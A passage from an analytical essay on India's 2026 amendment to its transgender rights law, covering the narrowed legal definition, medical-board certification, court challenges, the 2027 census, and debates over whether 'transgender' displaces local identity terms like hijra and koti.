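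A central registry also allows one office to undo a change that many others have relied on. In *Transgender identity cards issued before 2026 amendment to remain valid*, the legal reporter Debayan Roy describes Ankani Biswas's application to the Supreme Court about a card issued in February 2023. Biswas had used the card to change the name and gender on other official records. According to the application, in July 2026 the national portal displayed a different card in its place, with Biswas's birth name, a wrong date of birth and no official signature, and Biswas had received no notice. If this is true, every record that Biswas corrected with the original card now conflicts with the one on the portal.

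### Whom the 2026 amendment leaves out

On 13 March 2026 the government introduced a bill to amend the Act, and parliament passed it 12 days later. SCC Online's *What Has Changed for Transgender Persons in India?* gives 25 May 2026 as the date it took effect. The amendment deleted the right to self-perceived gender identity and replaced the general definition of a transgender person with a list.

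| Applicant | 2019 Act | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Hijra, kinner, aravani or jogta | Included by name | Included by name |
| Person with an intersex variation | Included | Included |
| Trans man or trans woman | Included, with or without surgery | No longer listed |
| Genderqueer person | Included | No longer listed |
| "Eunuch" | Not listed | Included by name |
| Person whom others forced into a transgender identity, for example by castration | Not listed | Included |

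A district magistrate still issues the certificate, but now only after examining the recommendation of a medical board headed by a senior government doctor. Hospitals must report gender-change surgery to the magistrate. The amendment also provides that the definition does not include, and never has included, people with "self-perceived sexual identities". That wording alarmed people who already held cards because it seemed to mean they had never qualified.

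It is unclear whether trans men and trans women can still qualify by medical means. Prerna takes the amendment to exclude those without medical certification, which suggests that those with it might still qualify. But the list does not mention people who chose to transition, and the amendment removed the words that covered them "irrespective" of surgery. Anyone who falls outside the list and cannot get a certificate as male or female keeps the gender recorded at birth, so for them India's gender field again has only two values, male and female.

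The new category also fits badly with how people describe themselves. Most intersex people regard themselves as men or women, yet the law now groups them under "transgender", while most Indians who call themselves trans are not on the law's list. Hijras are on the list, but PRS Legislative Research asks how a medical board could identify members of a socio-cultural group. A hijra belongs to a household under a guru, and a blood test cannot detect that membership. The board might look for castration, but not all hijras have undergone it. A koti who performs as a hijra at weddings and lives as a husband at home would be even harder to assess.

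### The government's reasons

In its statement of reasons, the government called the old definition "vague and broad" and said that officials could neither identify the people the law was meant to help nor apply other laws that depend on a person's gender. It wanted to protect people who face severe exclusion "due to biological reasons for no fault of their own", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Parliament passes Transgender Amendment Bill redefining "transgender person"*.

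The complaint about vagueness has some merit. The 2019 Act gave people a right to a self-perceived gender identity but required a certificate from a magistrate, without specifying what the magistrate should check. A government that pays benefits to a group also needs a rule for who belongs. In May 2026 the Supreme Court raised the possibility of people posing as transgender to get into welfare schemes.

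But Prerna notes that the government presented no evidence that the old definition was too broad, and the Act reserved no jobs or college places for an impostor to take. Officials often demanded proof that the law did not require, so the 5,566 rejected applications are not evidence of fraud. If false claims were a serious problem, the government could have punished the people who made them and left everyone else's right in place.

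The appeal to biology fits the list poorly because joining a hijra household, unlike having an intersex variation, is not biological. *Unveiling discrimination* (Hardgrove, 2024) describes how hijras usually leave their birth families when they join. Many do so because their families rejected them, but joining is still a decision. The government thus accepts a chosen way of life when it has an old Indian name, but rejects a trans man's account of himself because it is self-perceived.

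The amendment also created heavy penalties for forcing people into a transgender identity. Kidnapping and injuring an adult for this purpose now carries at least ten years in prison, and doing it to a child carries a life sentence. Forced castration is a terrible crime, but the general criminal code already punished kidnapping, grievous injury and trafficking. One of the new offences, coercing an adult to present as transgender and beg or do forced labour, carries a minimum of five years, less than the seven-year minimum for trafficking under the general code.

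Under the Act, the penalty for forcing a transgender person into bonded labour, driving them from their home or physically abusing them is still six months to two years in prison. Prerna also fears that police could use the new offences against hijra gharanas, because the law covers "inducement" as well as force. A guru who takes in a 17-year-old whose family has thrown them out might have to prove that she did not recruit them. British officials had a similar suspicion of hijras in 1871, and their word for hijras, "eunuch", is now back in the statute.

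### The court cases and the next census

Opponents challenged the amendment in several High Courts, including those of Delhi, Rajasthan, Karnataka and Kerala. When the government asked in June 2026 for the challenges to be heard together, its lawyer suggested that a larger bench might need to reconsider the principles of the NALSA judgment, according to IANS's *SC mulls hearing all pleas against Transgender Amendment Act* (2026). This suggests that the government sees a conflict between the amendment and the judgment. The Supreme Court then halted the High Court cases and took up the matter itself.

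By August the court had about 15 petitions before it. *Old transgender ID cards valid till law challenge decided* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that the government promised to treat cards issued before the amendment as valid until the court ruled. The judges declined to order the restoration of all cancelled cards and told the people affected to apply individually. They also postponed a decision on people still waiting for a card. For now, people with the same identity are treated differently depending on how quickly a magistrate's office dealt with their applications.

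In late October the judges also asked the government to respond to a petition from the women's group Women's Declaration International India. Roy reports in *PIL before Supreme Court flags impact of transgender law on biological women* that the group argued the amended Act could affect seats reserved for women, women's prisons and women's sport. The group's lawyer said that nobody opposed the right to identify as transgender. The petition shows that a third category does not settle who counts as a woman. A third category might have made that question easier if everyone outside the binary wanted one, but many trans women want to be recorded as female.

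Trans and feminist groups criticised the women's petition, according to Hindustan Times' *New plea in Transgender Act case before SC invites censure* (2026). The challenges were still pending in early November. A ruling against the amendment could restore self-identification, but officials would still have to follow it, and many did not follow the 2014 ruling.

Census 2027, India's first since 2011, will record the sex of each head of household as male, female or transgender. That will produce figures on how many households transgender people head and how those households live. But in a gharana of eight hijras headed by a guru, this question would cover only the guru. Replacing "other" with "transgender" also makes comparison with 2011 difficult, because someone who is neither a man nor a woman may not accept the new word, and a trans woman who would never have ticked "other" may choose it.

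The meaning of "transgender" has also become a legal question since 2011. A census taker who followed the amended Act would not record a trans man as transgender, while one who accepted people's own descriptions would. Activists told the Washington Blade that they worried about how census workers would treat transgender people. Official training material included instructions on privacy and sensitivity, but the public leaflets gave no specific guidance on how to record a transgender person.

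### Does "transgender" displace local words?

The argument over the word "transgender" began before the amendment. *Decolonizing Transgender in India* (2014), by the scholar Aniruddha Dutta and the Kolkata activist Raina Roy, argued that the term could itself displace other ways of understanding gender. Funders, charities and officials had spread it, partly through HIV programmes that needed to divide people into target groups. In these programmes, "transgender" became the general category, with "hijra" and "koti" as local examples of it.

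Dutta and Roy objected that the English word "transgender" separates gender identity from sexual orientation, so that a person is either a gay man or a trans woman, and separates trans people from those who are not trans. Many kotis do not divide themselves in these ways, but a health programme with one budget for "men who have sex with men" and another for "transgender" people has to put each of them under one heading. To keep the funding, a local group may encourage its members to describe themselves in the programme's terms.

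Class and language strengthen the effect. People who speak English can write grant applications and talk to ministers, so their vocabulary becomes the official one, and those who know only the local words need someone to interpret for them. Dutta and Roy wanted institutions to stop treating "transgender" as the standard into which every other term must be translated. They did not want to ban the word or return to a supposedly pure Indian vocabulary, and they recognised that people had adapted it to their own lives.

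Their account explains well how a word could displace others but does not measure how often this has happened. Someone may write "transgender" on a grant application and still use "koti" in a message to a friend, without losing anything. To show displacement, a researcher would have to find that younger people in these communities no longer know or use the older words, and that the change was greater where funded programmes had been more active.

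Hardgrove makes a related argument about class. She examines activist efforts to reform the role of hijras in Pakistan and a photo campaign about transgender people in India, and argues that activists who seek middle-class respectability can harm hijras. If a campaign presents transgender people as office workers who live with their families, viewers may conclude that hijras who collect money at weddings are less respectable. Her argument is plausible, but two cases cannot show how common the problem is. The trans women in Chennai who preferred ordinary jobs to ritual roles were poor, so the wish for an ordinary life isn't confined to the middle class.

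People have also won rights under the word "transgender" that they had not secured under any local term. The hijra activist Laxmi Narayan Tripathi joined the NALSA case, and the judgment covered hijras and other transgender people together. An umbrella term let communities with different languages, customs and gurus make one demand. It also helped people who had no older term. Most hijras are intersex or were assigned male at birth, as Hardgrove notes, so a trans man from a village in Bihar cannot simply call himself a hijra. When activists such as Grace Banu demand reserved jobs and college places for trans people, the general term covers enough people for politicians to notice.

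In the 2026 amendment, the government kept the Indian names and removed "trans-man", "trans-woman" and "genderqueer". This makes the decolonial argument harder to state, because the change may look like the preference for local concepts that critics of Western categories had wanted. But Dutta and Roy's complaint was that powerful institutions decide which words count, and the government has done that with different words. Being on the list did not give hijras control over who is a hijra, because a magistrate and a medical board now decide that.

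Some defenders of self-identification deny that it is a foreign import. The Queer Hindu Alliance, an advocacy group, told the government that Indian culture had considered the nature of the self for longer than any existing legal system. The claim is too general to test, but it shows that both sides of this dispute appeal to Indian tradition.

### Who gained, and who decided

Recognition helped tens of thousands of people get a document that matched what they said about themselves, and some used it to correct other records. When officials refused, people could cite the NALSA judgment, and High Courts accepted the argument. Trans men gained a good deal from recognition because no earlier category had included them, but they and trans women are now most at risk of losing it.

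Indian law still names hijras among the people eligible for recognition, but they have gained less from it than this suggests. Their documents say "transgender", not "hijra". Recognition did not bring them reserved places at national level. The records also group hijras with trans men, as an "other" box would, so they cannot show whether clinics turn hijras away more often.

India's experience is disappointing for advocates of more categories, because a third option existed for 17 years and was still so easy to narrow. Those who want only two sexes in official records have little reason to be pleased either. When the PAN form had just two options, its gender field stopped people from linking their own tax records. Having a medical board examine hijras does not give doctors or statisticians better data on sex.

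Supporters of community authority face a further problem, because hijras are not a nation with an elected council. Gurus would know who belongs to a household far better than a doctor would, but issuing the certificates would also give them power over junior members who want to leave and over kotis whom they do not accept. India has a National Council for Transgender Persons to advise the government, but members have said that nobody consulted them about the amendment, and two resigned. On the day parliament passed the bill, a Supreme Court-appointed committee headed by a former High Court judge urged the government to withdraw it.

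Judges granted the right to self-identification, and politicians later removed it. In between, magistrates and clerks decided how much the right meant in practice. The people whom the category describes could petition, protest and resign, but they never controlled it.

This is the clearest case in which a gender record could be epistemic violence. The board may overrule what applicants know about themselves, and those it refuses can lose documents and benefits. The government would reply that checking a claim is different from disbelieving the person who makes it, and for a welfare payment that can be true. But Brindaalakshmi points out that nobody asks other Indians for a medical certificate before recording them as men or women. A rule that accepts most people's word about their gender but sends transgender people to a doctor gives transgender people less credibility, whatever the officials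 who apply it may feel.
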